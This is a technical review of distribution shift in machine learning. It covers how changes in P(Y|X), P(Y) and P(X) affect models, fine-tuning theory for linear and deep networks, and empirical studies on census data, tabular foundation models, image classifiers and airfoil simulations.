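The relation often changes because a variable that affects the outcome is missing from the inputs and has a different distribution in the target. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a model that learned to predict employment in West Virginia without information on education, and did worse in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Suppose that among people with identical recorded inputs, 80% of those with a degree have a job, compared with 60% of those without. If a fifth of these people have degrees in one state and half do in the other, the correct prediction is 64% in the first state and 70% in the second. The effect of education on employment is the same in both states, so adding education to the inputs would turn this into a covariate shift.

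A missing variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome can change P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) at once (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, *When Shift Happens*, 2025). In the paper's simulation, the outcome rose with the input within each population, but a line fitted to all the populations together sloped down. Adding summary statistics of each population's inputs, such as their mean, recovered the right direction, and adding a variable related to the missing one improved predictions further. The paper uses this to explain an earlier finding that, on 16 tabular datasets, models using every available input did better on new populations than models restricted to likely causes of the outcome.

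Conditional shift can also occur when the definition of the outcome changes. In an example from *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018), a model predicts whether flu patients will recover or develop complications, and the definition of complications later expands to include more conditions. The patients are the same, but some now have a different label. *Dive into Deep Learning* lists job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness among the definitions that change over time.

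The mechanism that produces the outcome can also change. American states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so the same household may qualify in one state and not in another. Adding the state as an input would let a model account for this difference, but only if the training data included households from the state where the model is used. More information about the household itself would not help with this.

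### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

If P(Y|X) changes but P(X) does not, unlabelled target inputs cannot reveal the change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested this case in two domains, and none of its label-free warning measures changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs determine a model's target accuracy only if they also determine P(Y|X) in the target, which requires further assumptions.

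A few labels can distinguish between explanations that fit thousands of unlabelled inputs equally well. In the clinic example, if 30% of tests are positive, the prevalence could be 25%, or it could be 10% with the second infection present. In the first case 75% of the patients who test positive are sick, and in the second only 30% are. If a doctor checks ten patients who tested positive and chooses the first explanation when at least six are sick, the choice will be right more than 90% of the time in either case.

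### Relaxing the label-shift assumption

Some changes in how the classes look can be corrected without labels, although they break the label-shift assumption that P(X|Y) stays fixed. Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, allow P(X|Y) to change by a factor h(x) that is the same for every class:

q(x|y) = h(x) p(x|y)

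Label shift is the special case h(x) = 1. By Bayes' rule,

q(y|x) ∝ h(x) p(y|x) q(y)/p(y)

Because h(x) is the same for every class, it cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to 1. The correction is then the same as for label shift and doesn't require estimating h. Lang and Liu prove that unlabelled target inputs are enough to identify the new class proportions if no class's input distribution is a weighted combination of the others.

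A new camera that takes brighter photographs fits this assumption if brightness is unrelated to the species in the picture. Lang and Liu give the example of patients with a known disease whose symptoms changed after the COVID-19 pandemic, but this fits only if the change multiplies the frequency of each set of symptoms by the same factor for every disease. The second infection in the clinic example breaks the assumption because it makes positive results more common only among healthy patients. With two classes and a single informative yes-or-no test, h(x) must equal 1, so the framework reduces to label shift.

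Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, relax the assumption differently. They let the outcome proportions change by a different amount in each group z, such as an age group, while each class within a group looks the same as before. The correction then uses the proportions within the group:

q(y|x,z) ∝ p(y|x,z) q(y|z)/p(y|z)

In one example, a disease affects 40% of older people and 20% of younger people in the source data, and 50% and 10% in the target data. If the two age groups are equally large, the overall rate is 30% in both datasets, so a method that corrects only for label shift would change nothing. But symptoms that indicated a 50% chance of disease in the source data should indicate a 60% chance for an older patient and 31% for a younger one in the target data.

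If a disease becomes more common among older people and rarer among younger ones, the change is a conditional shift, because no correction for the overall proportions can account for it. Unlabelled inputs can still reveal the shift, because symptoms of the disease also become more common in the older group and rarer in the younger one. On MIMIC, a database of hospital patients, a method that uses these changes within groups classified target patients more accurately than methods designed for label shift, especially when the overall rate had not changed. The method depends on choosing the right groups and on the disease looking the same within each group.

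### When both rules are linear

If no such assumption holds, the model has to learn the change from labelled target examples. A linear model shows how much of the change can be learned from a few examples. Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of d inputs, with weights θS in the source and θT in the target. Suppose also that pretraining has learned θS exactly and that fine-tuning uses n target examples without noise. If n is less than d, many sets of weights fit these examples perfectly.

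Gradient descent settles on one of those sets of weights. Each update adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights change only in directions that the training inputs cover. Suppose a model has two inputs, its pretrained weights are θS = (1, 1), and the correct weights for the target task are θT = (2, 2). The only target example has a first input of 1 and a second input of 0. Fine-tuning raises the first weight to 2 and leaves the second at 1. The model then fits its training example but is still wrong whenever the second input is not zero.

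Now suppose that the inputs are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. If they are also normally distributed with variance 1, then n examples on average remove a fraction n/d of the squared difference between the two rules. The expected squared error after fine-tuning is

(1 − n/d) ‖θT − θS‖²

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A from-scratch control that starts with all weights at zero has an expected error of

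(1 − n/d) ‖θT‖²

Pretraining therefore helps only if the target rule is closer to the source rule than to zero. The table gives the errors for d = 100, n = 20 and rules of length 1.

| Angle between the rules | Error after pretraining and fine-tuning | Error from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.80 |
| 30° | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| 60° | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90° | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 180° | 3.20 | 0.80 |

At 30 degrees, the from-scratch control would need about 79 examples to match the pretrained model's error with 20. At 60 degrees pretraining brings no gain, and at larger angles it increases the error, which is called negative transfer. Both error formulas contain the factor 1 − n/d, so extra target examples reduce both errors, to zero when n = d, but do not change which starting point is better.

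The lengths of the rules matter as well as the angle between them. If the source rule points in the same direction as the target rule but is twice as long, their difference is as long as the target rule, and pretraining again brings no gain.

### Strong and weak directions

Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, give the error for this general case as

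‖Σ^(1/2) P⊥ (θT − θS)‖²

P⊥ keeps only the part of the difference that lies outside the directions covered by the fine-tuning examples. Σ, the covariance of the target inputs, gives more weight to errors in directions where those inputs vary more.

A difference between the rules in a strong direction, one where the inputs vary a lot, causes more error at first, but fine-tuning corrects it quickly. In Shachaf and colleagues' upper bound on the error, the part due to strong directions shrinks in proportion to n^−1.5, where n is the number of fine-tuning examples, while the part due to weak directions shrinks only as n^−0.5. They tested this in a simulation with 1,000 directions, 50 of which had a variance of 1.5 and the rest 0.3. Before fine-tuning, a difference of a given length causes five times as much error in the strong directions as in the weak ones. With very few examples, the error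 was still higher when the difference was in the strong directions, but it fell sharply with more examples and reached zero well before n reached 1,000.

Shachaf and colleagues also pretrained linear models to separate one pair of handwritten digits, then fine-tuned them on another pair. With 15 target examples, their bound explained 89% of the variation in error between tasks, compared with 68% for the squared distance between the two rules. With 30 examples, the figures were 69% and 62%. Each figure comes from only 20 pairs of tasks, but they suggest that where two rules differ predicts error better than how far apart they are, at least in very small samples.

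### What depth changes

A network with several layers and no nonlinear step between them still computes a weighted sum of its inputs, but fine-tuning it gives a different result. Shachaf and colleagues prove that, as the number of layers grows, the final weights approach

(‖P∥θT‖ / ‖P∥θS‖) P⊥θS + P∥θT

P∥ keeps the part of a rule that lies in the directions covered by the training examples. As in the single-layer model, fine-tuning learns the target rule in those directions. In the remaining directions, it keeps the source rule but rescales it by the ratio learned in the covered directions. In the example with two inputs, the first weight doubles from 1 to 2, so the second doubles too. After a single example, the deep network reaches the correct weights, (2, 2).

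Depth therefore removes the problem of a source rule that is too long or too short. Suppose the source rule is three times as long as the target rule and 30 degrees away from it. With d = 100 and n = 20, a single-layer model has an expected error of 3.84 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.80 after training from scratch. For a very deep network, the fine-tuning error stays close to 0.2, though the gain still disappears at an angle of about 60 degrees. The formula describes an infinitely deep network, but the effect already appeared in simulations with a few layers.

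Freezing the early layers of these networks is harmful because pretraining starts from very small weights. Shachaf and colleagues prove that if the first layer stays frozen during fine-tuning, the network can only learn a multiple of the source rule, however many target examples it has. This happens because pretraining on a single outcome reduces the first layer to one feature, the source prediction itself. Larger starting weights or pretraining on several tasks might prevent this.

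For networks with a nonlinear step, the analysis gives only an upper bound, which covers two very wide layers whose weights barely move during training. Its main term is proportional to ‖θT − θS‖/√n. All the results for linear rules assume noise-free labels and a perfectly learned source rule.

### Shared features with different rules

So far, fine-tuning has started from the complete source rule. Practitioners often keep only the pretrained features and train a new head, which makes a changed rule less harmful if it is a new combination of the same features. Suppose that only ten of the 100 inputs matter, the same ten in source and target, but with unrelated weights. The two rules are then at right angles on average, so starting from the source rule gives an expected error of 1.60, twice the error from scratch. But if the pretrained features contain only these ten inputs, a new head has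 ten weights to learn, and 20 noise-free examples determine them exactly.

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) study this change in networks where each input has its own hidden weight and output weight. Before fine-tuning, they reset the output weights so that the network predicts zero for every input. The hidden weights still make it easier to learn from inputs that mattered in the source task, even when the source and target weights are statistically independent.

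How much pretraining helps depends on the size of the network's weights before pretraining. For some starting sizes, pretraining has no effect on the fine-tuned model. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers let the network reuse and refine its features, which worked best when the target needed only some of the source features. Experiments with image networks and with transformers trained on arithmetic showed a similar dependence. The theory relies partly on a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous.

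### Moving between American states with 32 labels

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested fine-tuning under conditional shift on a much larger scale. They used three prediction tasks based on American census data:

- Income: whether a working person earns at least $50,000 a year.
- Mobility: whether a person aged 18 to 35 has moved in the past year.
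- Public coverage: whether a person under 65 with a low income has public health insurance.

They trained models on one state and tested them on another, using 2,550 ordered pairs of states per task and 7,650 across all tasks. They attributed most of the loss in performance to changes in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and outcomes. To do this, they used the method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, which splits a drop in performance into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to changes in that relation.

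Their approach turns each row of data into text, with phrases such as "The [feature name] is [value]" and the name of the state. e5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion weights, converts this text into 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. A much smaller network then predicts the outcome from the embedding. Zeng and colleagues trained the small network on 20,000 labelled people from the source state and fine-tuned it on 32 from the target state. They used another 32 target labels to choose settings such as the learning rate. The language model stayed frozen, so only the small network, which still has more than four million weights, adapted to the new state.

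They compared this approach with methods that use the original tabular data, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They counted only the pairs of states where the best method beat the runner-up by more than one percentage point. The table shows how often the embedding approach was best in those pairs.

| Task | Clear wins without fine-tuning | Clear wins after fine-tuning on 32 labels |
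|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Mobility | 78% | 86% |
| Public coverage | 45% | 56% |

These shares measure how the approach ranks against others, but not how much fine-tuning improves it. The two columns can also include different pairs, because whether a pair has a clear winner depends on which methods are compared. The change from 85% to 86% is too small to mean much.

The average gains are more informative. On public coverage, fine-tuning raised the macro F1 score, which weights both classes equally, by 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs and by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the largest changes in P(Y|X). In those 500 pairs, the embeddings did not help before fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned network beat XGBoost by 2.2 points. On income, the gain was about nine times as large in the 100 worst pairs as overall.

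Part of the gain could have come from having more target labels, because the fine-tuned network used 64 and most other methods used 32. Zeng and colleagues checked this by letting the version that wasn't fine-tuned use all 64 labels to choose its settings. Fine-tuning on half of the labels was still clearly better on mobility and public coverage, but only slightly better on income.

Tuning the whole small network worked about as well as LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the network's layers. Adding an embedding of the Wikipedia text on each state's economy raised the score on public coverage by a further 1.4 points but lowered the score on mobility.

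Just 32 labels can improve a network with 4,096 input features. If the features varied equally in every direction and the rules were linear, 32 examples would remove less than 1% of the squared difference between two states' rules. The gains would be easier to explain if the rules differed mainly in the few directions in which the features vary most, the case that Shachaf and colleagues found easiest to correct. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the language model's knowledge of the world makes the states' rules more alike to begin with, but they did not test this explanation.

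The experiment also doesn't isolate conditional shift as defined here, because Zeng and colleagues count every change in P(Y|X), including any that a new outcome rate alone would cause. If public insurance is more common in one state, a new offset in the head might provide some of the gain. They did not train the small network from scratch on the target labels, so the results show that fine-tuning improves a source-trained model, but not how much the source data contributed.

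### Newer models for tables

The comparison included two models that learn from labelled examples in their input without updating their weights. TabPFN, which is pretrained on synthetic tables, received 1,024 labelled rows from the source state. The language model GPT-4o mini received 32 from the target state. The fine-tuned network clearly beat both, but newer versions of TabPFN and several competing models have appeared since.

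Tests show that the newer models are still vulnerable to shift. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared the second version of TabPFN with six other methods on nine datasets. XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both covariate and conditional shift, with a larger lead under conditional shift. However, the two kinds of shift came from different datasets, so other differences between those datasets may partly explain the larger lead.

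Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models, including the third version of TabPFN, on up to three datasets. They report that every model performed worse under shift, with losses of 0.003 to 0.060 in the area under the ROC curve. The losses were largest when models trained on children from some income groups predicted lead poisoning in children from other groups.

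Loza and colleagues describe the shift in another of their datasets, on home loans, as label shift. But the area under the ROC curve fell, which pure label shift would not cause, so either something else also shifted or the fall was due to chance. The unshifted test set had only 278 people, so the area measured on it has a standard error of about 0.03.

Another possible remedy is to pretrain on synthetic tables in which the relations between variables change over time, as was done for Drift-Resilient TabPFN. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 14 datasets, this model's accuracy on shifted data was on average 1.4 percentage points lower than the ordinary model's. However, few of those shifts were changes over time, which the model was designed to handle. Nguyen and colleagues propose a warning system that needs no labels from the new data, but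 they list pure conditional shift among the cases it cannot cover.

None of these three studies gave the models labelled examples from the target. TabPFN can take such examples as part of its input, so a direct counterpart to Zeng and colleagues' experiment would be to add 32 labelled rows from the new state to the rows from the old one.

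## Does a change in outcomes do more harm than a change in inputs?

A change in outcomes arguably does more harm than a change in inputs because more source data cannot correct the errors it causes. Suppose the labels contain no noise and a pretrained model has learned the source rule perfectly for every possible input. Under covariate shift, the rule stays the same, so the model makes no mistakes on the target. If the target rule gives a different answer for 20% of target inputs, the model is wrong on those 20%.

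In their 2026 survey of medical imaging, Abdelsamea and colleagues call a change in P(Y|X) the most severe form of shift, and give new diagnostic criteria as an example. They consider label shift milder, along with covariate shift, because reweighting can often correct for part of it. Their ranking therefore supports the claim that a change in outcomes does more harm only if "outcomes" means P(Y|X). They argue for the ranking from the definitions and offer no measurements.

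A "change in outcomes" can mean a change in P(Y) or a change in P(Y|X). *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses "outcome shift" in the second sense, and splits a drop in performance into a part due to the inputs and a part due to the rule that relates inputs to outcomes. The claim that a change in outcomes does more harm than a change in inputs therefore needs a separate test for each meaning.

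### If "outcomes" means P(Y)

The test in the clinic example is right for 90% of patients whether half or a tenth of them are sick. At the second clinic, no other way of using the result would be right more often, so keeping the old decision rule loses no accuracy, and only the probabilities need correcting.

A larger label shift does leave accuracy below what is achievable. At a prevalence of 1%, the test is still right for 90% of patients, but calling everyone healthy would be right for 99%. That would also miss every sick patient, so accuracy may be the wrong goal. A patient who tests positive now has only an 8% chance of disease. A single new offset in the head corrects all these probabilities.

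A change in P(Y) does not always do more harm than a change in inputs. A change in inputs can do no harm, as when the model has already learned the rule that holds in the new region. But it can also make the model useless, as in the example where reversing the sign of every input set all the features to zero, and no new offset could repair the network.

### If "outcomes" means P(Y|X)

Before fine-tuning, a change in P(Y|X) can do more harm than a change in inputs, but after fine-tuning it can do less. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on surgical fine-tuning, the unadapted network did far worse on renumbered classes than on severely corrupted images. After they tuned whichever part of the network worked best, accuracy was higher on the renumbered classes (93.8%) than on the corrupted images (82.8%).

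Renumbering is an unusually easy change of rule because the old features work perfectly for the new labels. Corruption also removes information from the images, which fine-tuning cannot restore. In the linear examples, where fine-tuning started from the whole source rule, the error was twice that of training from scratch when the target rule was at right angles to the source rule. A change in P(Y|X) can therefore be easy or hard to repair, depending on whether the new rule can reuse the old features.

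### An error bound with a term for each change

Learning theory has a standard limit on how badly a classifier can do after a shift, and it treats the two changes alike. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, credit it to work by Ben-David and colleagues from 2006 and 2010. For two classes and labels without noise,

target error ≤ source error + rule change + input change

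The rule change is the share of source inputs for which the source and target rules give different answers. The input change is the total variation distance between the source and target input distributions.

The proof changes the labeling rule first and then the inputs. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of source inputs, the source and target rules disagree on 10% of them, and the total variation distance between source and target inputs is 0.2. Marking the classifier's answers on the source inputs by the target rule can raise its error by at most 10 percentage points, to 15%. Replacing the source inputs with target inputs can make the inputs it gets wrong more common by at most 20 points, so the target error is at most 35%. An extra percentage point of either disagreement or total variation raises this limit by one point.

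Both terms can add their full amount to the target error. If the inputs stay the same and the classifier matches the source rule exactly, its target error equals the size of the rule change. If the target contains inputs that the source never did, the classifier may be right on every source input and wrong on every new one. But it could also be right on the new inputs, whereas it cannot avoid the error from a changed rule when the inputs stay the same. This is the strongest theoretical support for the claim that a change in outcomes does more harm, and it applies before the model has seen any target labels.

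The bound is often too loose to be useful. Photographs and X-rays hardly overlap, so the total variation between them is close to 1 and the limit on the error is 100%. A sharper version counts only differences in the regions where two of the available classifiers would disagree. It also replaces the rule change with the smallest combined source and target error that any one available classifier could achieve. As Feng and Tian note, that term mixes the effects of the input change and the rule change. For example, no straight line fits y = x² well both between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2, so the corresponding term for numerical outcomes is positive even though the rule never changes.

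Labelled target examples limit the harm from both changes. Feng and Tian describe a method that trains on a weighted mixture of source and target data, but drops the source data if the estimated shift is too large. Up to constant factors, its error exceeds that of the best available classifier by at most

√(V/(M + N)) + min(shift, √(V/N))

Here M and N are the numbers of source and target examples, V is the VC dimension, and "shift" is the sum of the two shift terms in the sharper bound. With V = 10, N = 1,000 and constants of 1, no shift of either kind can add more than 10 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such safeguard, so it can still cause negative transfer.

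The size of the rule change can be undefined. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that source data cannot determine the source rule for inputs absent from the source. If the source has only photographs and the target only cartoons, the share of inputs on which the rules disagree could be anything from 0 to 1.

Chen and Xia instead match source inputs with nearby target inputs and compare the outcomes across each pair. This gives a definite number, but it can include the effect of a change in inputs. For example, if y = x² in both source and target, with source inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and target inputs between 1 and 2, the average difference in outcome across pairs is 7/3 − 1/3 = 2, however one pairs them. The measured change in the rule linking inputs to outcomes is therefore 2, although the rule has not changed.

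### Does pretraining protect against the shift?

The bound applies to any classifier, so it cannot show whether pretraining makes a model more robust. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) studied this for the deployment gap and found that pretraining helped with inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data. Pretraining did not help when the deployment data contained nothing new but the fine-tuning data was a biased sample of it.

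Their measure, effective robustness, is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds that of from-scratch models with the same accuracy on familiar data. Among models trained from scratch, accuracy on familiar data usually predicts accuracy on shifted data closely. If from-scratch models with 80% accuracy on familiar data typically reach 65% on shifted data, a pretrained model that scores 80% and 72% has an effective robustness of 7 percentage points.

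They started with 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on it. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on sketches. None had more than 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs that closely resembles the original, although the largest model had a billion weights and was pretrained on two billion captioned images.

To find the cause, Cohen-Wang and colleagues created four shifts by altering ImageNet. They compared a vision transformer trained from scratch with two pretrained ones, CLIP and AugReg.

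| Shift | Fine-tuning data | Deployment data | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | Half the images have a colour tint specific to their class, the rest a random one | All tints are random | Near zero |
| Label shift | 500 of the 1,000 classes supply 20% of the images | The same 500 classes supply 80% | Near zero |
| New tint | No tint | Random tints | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright images | Images flipped top to bottom | Substantial |

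Probing before fine-tuning did not improve effective robustness to the misleading tint or the label shift. Neither did starting CLIP from its text descriptions of the classes.

When Cohen-Wang and colleagues made label shift more severe by cutting the rarer 500 classes to 10% or 15% of the images, effective robustness was slightly negative. These negative values mean little because the from-scratch model's accuracy on familiar data no longer predicted its accuracy on shifted data well, which made the baseline unreliable.

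A theorem about logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, helps explain the pattern. As in the linear models of the previous section, training changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs cover. In those directions, it reaches the same weights from any starting point, so pretraining can affect predictions only for inputs that vary in other directions. The theorem applies only if no linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly. With 30 examples and 512 features, some linear classifier almost always can, so the theorem does not cover the smallest fine-tuning samples.

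Natural shifts showed a similar pattern. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which sketches and artistic renditions could pass for ImageNet photographs. Pretraining helped much more on the images that could not pass, even after the researchers adjusted for those images being harder to classify. But only 162 of about 50,900 sketches looked like ImageNet photographs, so a single model's accuracy on them has a standard error of up to 4 percentage points.

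In the study, how much pretraining protected a model depended on whether the deployment data contained anything new. The study does not separate changes in inputs from changes in outcomes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that covariate shift and label shift typically introduce nothing new. For example, if the fine-tuning data include some night photographs and the deployment data include more, that is a covariate shift, but their results suggest that pretraining would add little protection. None of the four constructed shifts was a pure change in P(Y|X), so they cannot show how such a change compares with the others.

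Pretraining can also make a model less robust to new inputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to tennis balls, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them.

### No benefit is not the same as damage

An effective robustness of zero means that the pretrained model does as well on the shifted data as a from-scratch model with the same accuracy on familiar data. It does not mean that the shift has damaged the features. The pretrained model may still be more accurate than any model trained from scratch on the same small sample. Suppose a from-scratch model scores 70% on familiar data and 52% on shifted data, while a pretrained one scores 80% and 65%. If both lie on the usual trend, the effective robustness is zero, yet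 pretraining has added 13 points on the shifted data.

A model can also have good features but make poor predictions. Mai and colleagues found this for missing classes, where an offset recovered much of the lost accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured predictions without such a correction, so their result shows that pretraining does not remove the need to correct for label shift.

Better fine-tuning data can remove a bias that pretraining leaves in place. In CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can learn to use gender to predict hair colour. CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness on the combination of gender and hair colour where it did worst.

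Cohen-Wang and colleagues then made a set of just 64 images. They started with 32 photographs of women and used an image-editing model to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, so that the two classes differed in almost nothing else. CLIP fine-tuned on these 64 images was more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on the whole dataset, and still had high overall accuracy. Models trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust, but needed many more of them to reach a similar accuracy. Pretraining also helped the model apply what it had learned from women to men.

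Someone with only 64 images might not match this result. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by training models on 32 different samples from a pool of 16,000 original and edited images. They also started CLIP from text descriptions of the two hair colours, so it could already do the task to some extent. A simpler sample of 64 women, half of them blond, also worked, but less effectively than the edited pairs.

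Pretraining and removing bias can also complement each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested models on satellite images from later years than the training data and measured accuracy in the region where each model did worst. Pretraining improved this accuracy, as did retraining the last layer on data that gave every region equal weight. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, and the model that combined them was the most robust.

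### Skewed classes against noisy images

In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) more directly compare a change in P(Y) with a change in the images. They trained a generator for each of three classes (cats, dogs and wild animals) and used it to make artificial photographs, so they could change the class proportions without changing how each class looks.

They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on 5,000 generated images, a fifth of which they set aside for validation. In some samples they skewed the classes, and in others they added random noise to each pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. They always tested on the same 2,000 images, without added noise. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over three runs.

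| Fine-tuning sample | Accuracy on test images | Accuracy on validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Equal classes, no noise | 97.7 ± 0.1 | 98.2 |
| Classes 50/30/20, no noise | 97.5 ± 0.1 | 98.4 |
| Classes 70/20/10, no noise | 97.4 ± 0.2 | 98.8 |
| Equal classes, noise 0.05 | 97.6 ± 0.1 | 98.1 |
| Equal classes, noise 0.10 | 95.7 ± 0.9 | 98.0 |
| Equal classes, noise 0.15 | 76.9 ± 13.0 | 98.0 |
| Classes 70/20/10, noise 0.10 | 95.7 ± 1.0 | 99.3 |

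The most skewed sample reduced performance by 0.3 percentage points, while the strongest noise reduced it by about 21. Adding class skew to moderate noise made almost no further difference. For P(Y), these results contradict the common claim that a change in outcomes does more harm than a change in inputs.

The size of the loss from noise is very uncertain. With three runs and a standard deviation of 13 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 45% to 100%. But the losses grow steadily with the noise, so the effect is unlikely to be only chance.

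The direction of the shift matters too. Khorasani and colleagues fine-tuned on noisy images and tested on clean ones, whereas practitioners more often worry about fine-tuning on clean data and meeting noisy cases later. The model correctly classified 98% of the validation images, which came from the same noisy sample, so the noisy images still held enough information to tell the classes apart. This counts against their explanation that performance fell because noise destroys the features classifiers depend on. The model had adapted to noise and then failed on clean images, possibly because its normalization layers had adjusted to noisy inputs, though the paper does not test this.

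The three classes were also easy to tell apart. The best possible accuracy was 99.8%, and ImageNet already contains cats, dogs and many wild animals. Label shift does little harm when the model is nearly certain of each label. A model trained on the most skewed sample underestimates the odds of the rarest class against the most common one by a factor of 7. If the correct odds for an image are 1,000 to 1, the model gives about 143 to 1 and still picks the right class. If the correct odds were 5 to 1, as they might be for a blurry X-ray, the same error would change the answer. Even the rarest class had about 400 training images, but in a sample of 100 it would have had ten.

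Khorasani and colleagues also claim that skewed classes and noise had very different effects at comparable KL divergences, and conclude that the type of shift matters far more than its size. In their appendix, however, they define the divergence using only the class proportions, which noise does not change. The reported value is 0.29 for the most skewed sample and about 0.0001 for all the samples with noise and equal classes. A divergence between the images themselves would include the changes to almost 200,000 pixel values per image, and would probably be far larger than 0.29. The experiment therefore shows that these amounts of noise did more harm than these skews, but not that noise does more harm than skew when the shifts are equal in size.

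Noise is also a class-conditional shift, so it does not isolate a change in P(X). The labelling rule was the same in every sample, so the experiment does not test the claim about P(Y|X). Khorasani and colleagues did not repeat these tests with a network trained from scratch, so we cannot tell from the results whether pretraining reduced the harm.

### Adding new physics to new shapes

The airfoil study mentioned earlier, *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, tests a change in the rule, but only in combination with a change in the inputs. The network predicts the airflow around an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, from its shape and three operating conditions: the speed, the angle of the wing, and the Reynolds number, which measures how strong inertia is relative to viscosity.

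Pretraining used 254,909 simulations of conventional airfoils. Both target tasks cover the same ranges of operating conditions but use a different family of airfoils, whose shapes keep the flow smooth over more of the wing. The shape-only task uses the same equations as pretraining, so the same airfoil under the same conditions would have the same airflow in source and target. This makes it a covariate shift. In the shape-and-physics task, the simulations also model where smooth flow turns turbulent. The same airfoil under the same conditions can then have a different airflow, which adds a conditional shift.

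Before fine-tuning, the change in shape was enough to make the predictions nearly useless. The average error in lift was 88% of the average lift in the shape-only task and 94% in the shape-and-physics task. Always predicting zero lift would give 100%. The simulation grid also changed slightly between source and target, which may account for some of the error. Even so, the predictions were already so poor in the shape-only task that adding the change in physics could do little more harm.

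The study then measured the sample-efficiency gain, which is how many times more target data a network trained from scratch needs to match the fine-tuned one. The table gives the average over three random samples of the target data, with the range in brackets.

| Target simulations used for fine-tuning | Gain, shape only | Gain, shape and physics |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.25 (3.16–3.38) | 2.58 (2.35–2.81) |
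| 5,000 | 1.56 (1.52–1.60) | 1.86 (1.73–2.03) |
| 10,000 | 1.37 (1.18–1.47) | 1.70 (1.58–1.81) |

When the physics changed too, pretraining helped about a fifth less with 1,000 simulations but more with 5,000, so the change did not reduce its benefit by a fixed amount. The last figure in the table is based on two samples, because in the third the from-scratch network never matched the pretrained one.

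The gain compares the pretrained model with a network trained from scratch, so the reversal could arise because the from-scratch network learns slowly rather than because new physics made the pretrained model better. In the shape-only task, the from-scratch network had almost caught up with the pretrained one once it had all 36,412 training simulations. In the shape-and-physics task, a small gap remained with all 34,585. Both networks also made larger errors relative to the average lift in the shape-and-physics task, which suggests that it is harder.

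The difference in gains at 1,000 simulations is also less certain than the separate ranges suggest. Its 95% interval is 0.03 to 1.25 after allowing for the choice of both training samples and test airfoils. The study included no from-scratch networks trained on between 1,000 and 5,000 simulations, so the gains at 1,000 depend on interpolation. Two other interpolation methods gave gains of 2.8 against 2.2 and 4.8 against 3.6, in the same order.

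The choice of target data mattered as well. Spreading 1,000 simulations over 851 airfoils, instead of simulating fewer airfoils under more conditions each, raised the gain from 3.3 to 4.0 in the shape-only task. In the shape-and-physics task, the gain rose only from 2.6 to 2.7, which is within the variation between samples. A possible reason is that a wider range of shapes makes up for what pretraining lacked when only the shapes are new, but cannot make up for source data that lacks the new physics.

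Most of what the network had learned in pretraining remained useful. In the shape-only task, training only a small added module, with 5% as many weights as the frozen pretrained network, recovered 83% of the advantage that full fine-tuning had over training from scratch. The same module on a frozen network with random weights did much worse than training from scratch, so the benefit came from the pretrained features.

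The 83% comes from a single sample of the target data. The study's other error figures imply a share of 93% for the shape-and-physics task when simulations were chosen the same way. When the simulations covered as many airfoils as possible, the shares were 81% for shape only and 60% for shape and physics. These figures do not show whether a change in physics makes frozen features less useful.

No task changed the physics while keeping the old shapes, so the study can show what a change in the rule adds to a change in inputs, but not which does more harm alone. All the transfer experiments also used the same kind of network.

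### Which part each shift damages

How often each shift occurs depends on the field. Zeng and colleagues argue that changes in the inputs dominate in computer vision because people label the same picture consistently. Changes in P(Y|X) are more common in tabular data, where variables that affect the outcome are often missing. They are therefore a greater concern with census data than with photographs, though 32 labels from the new state were enough for useful gains.

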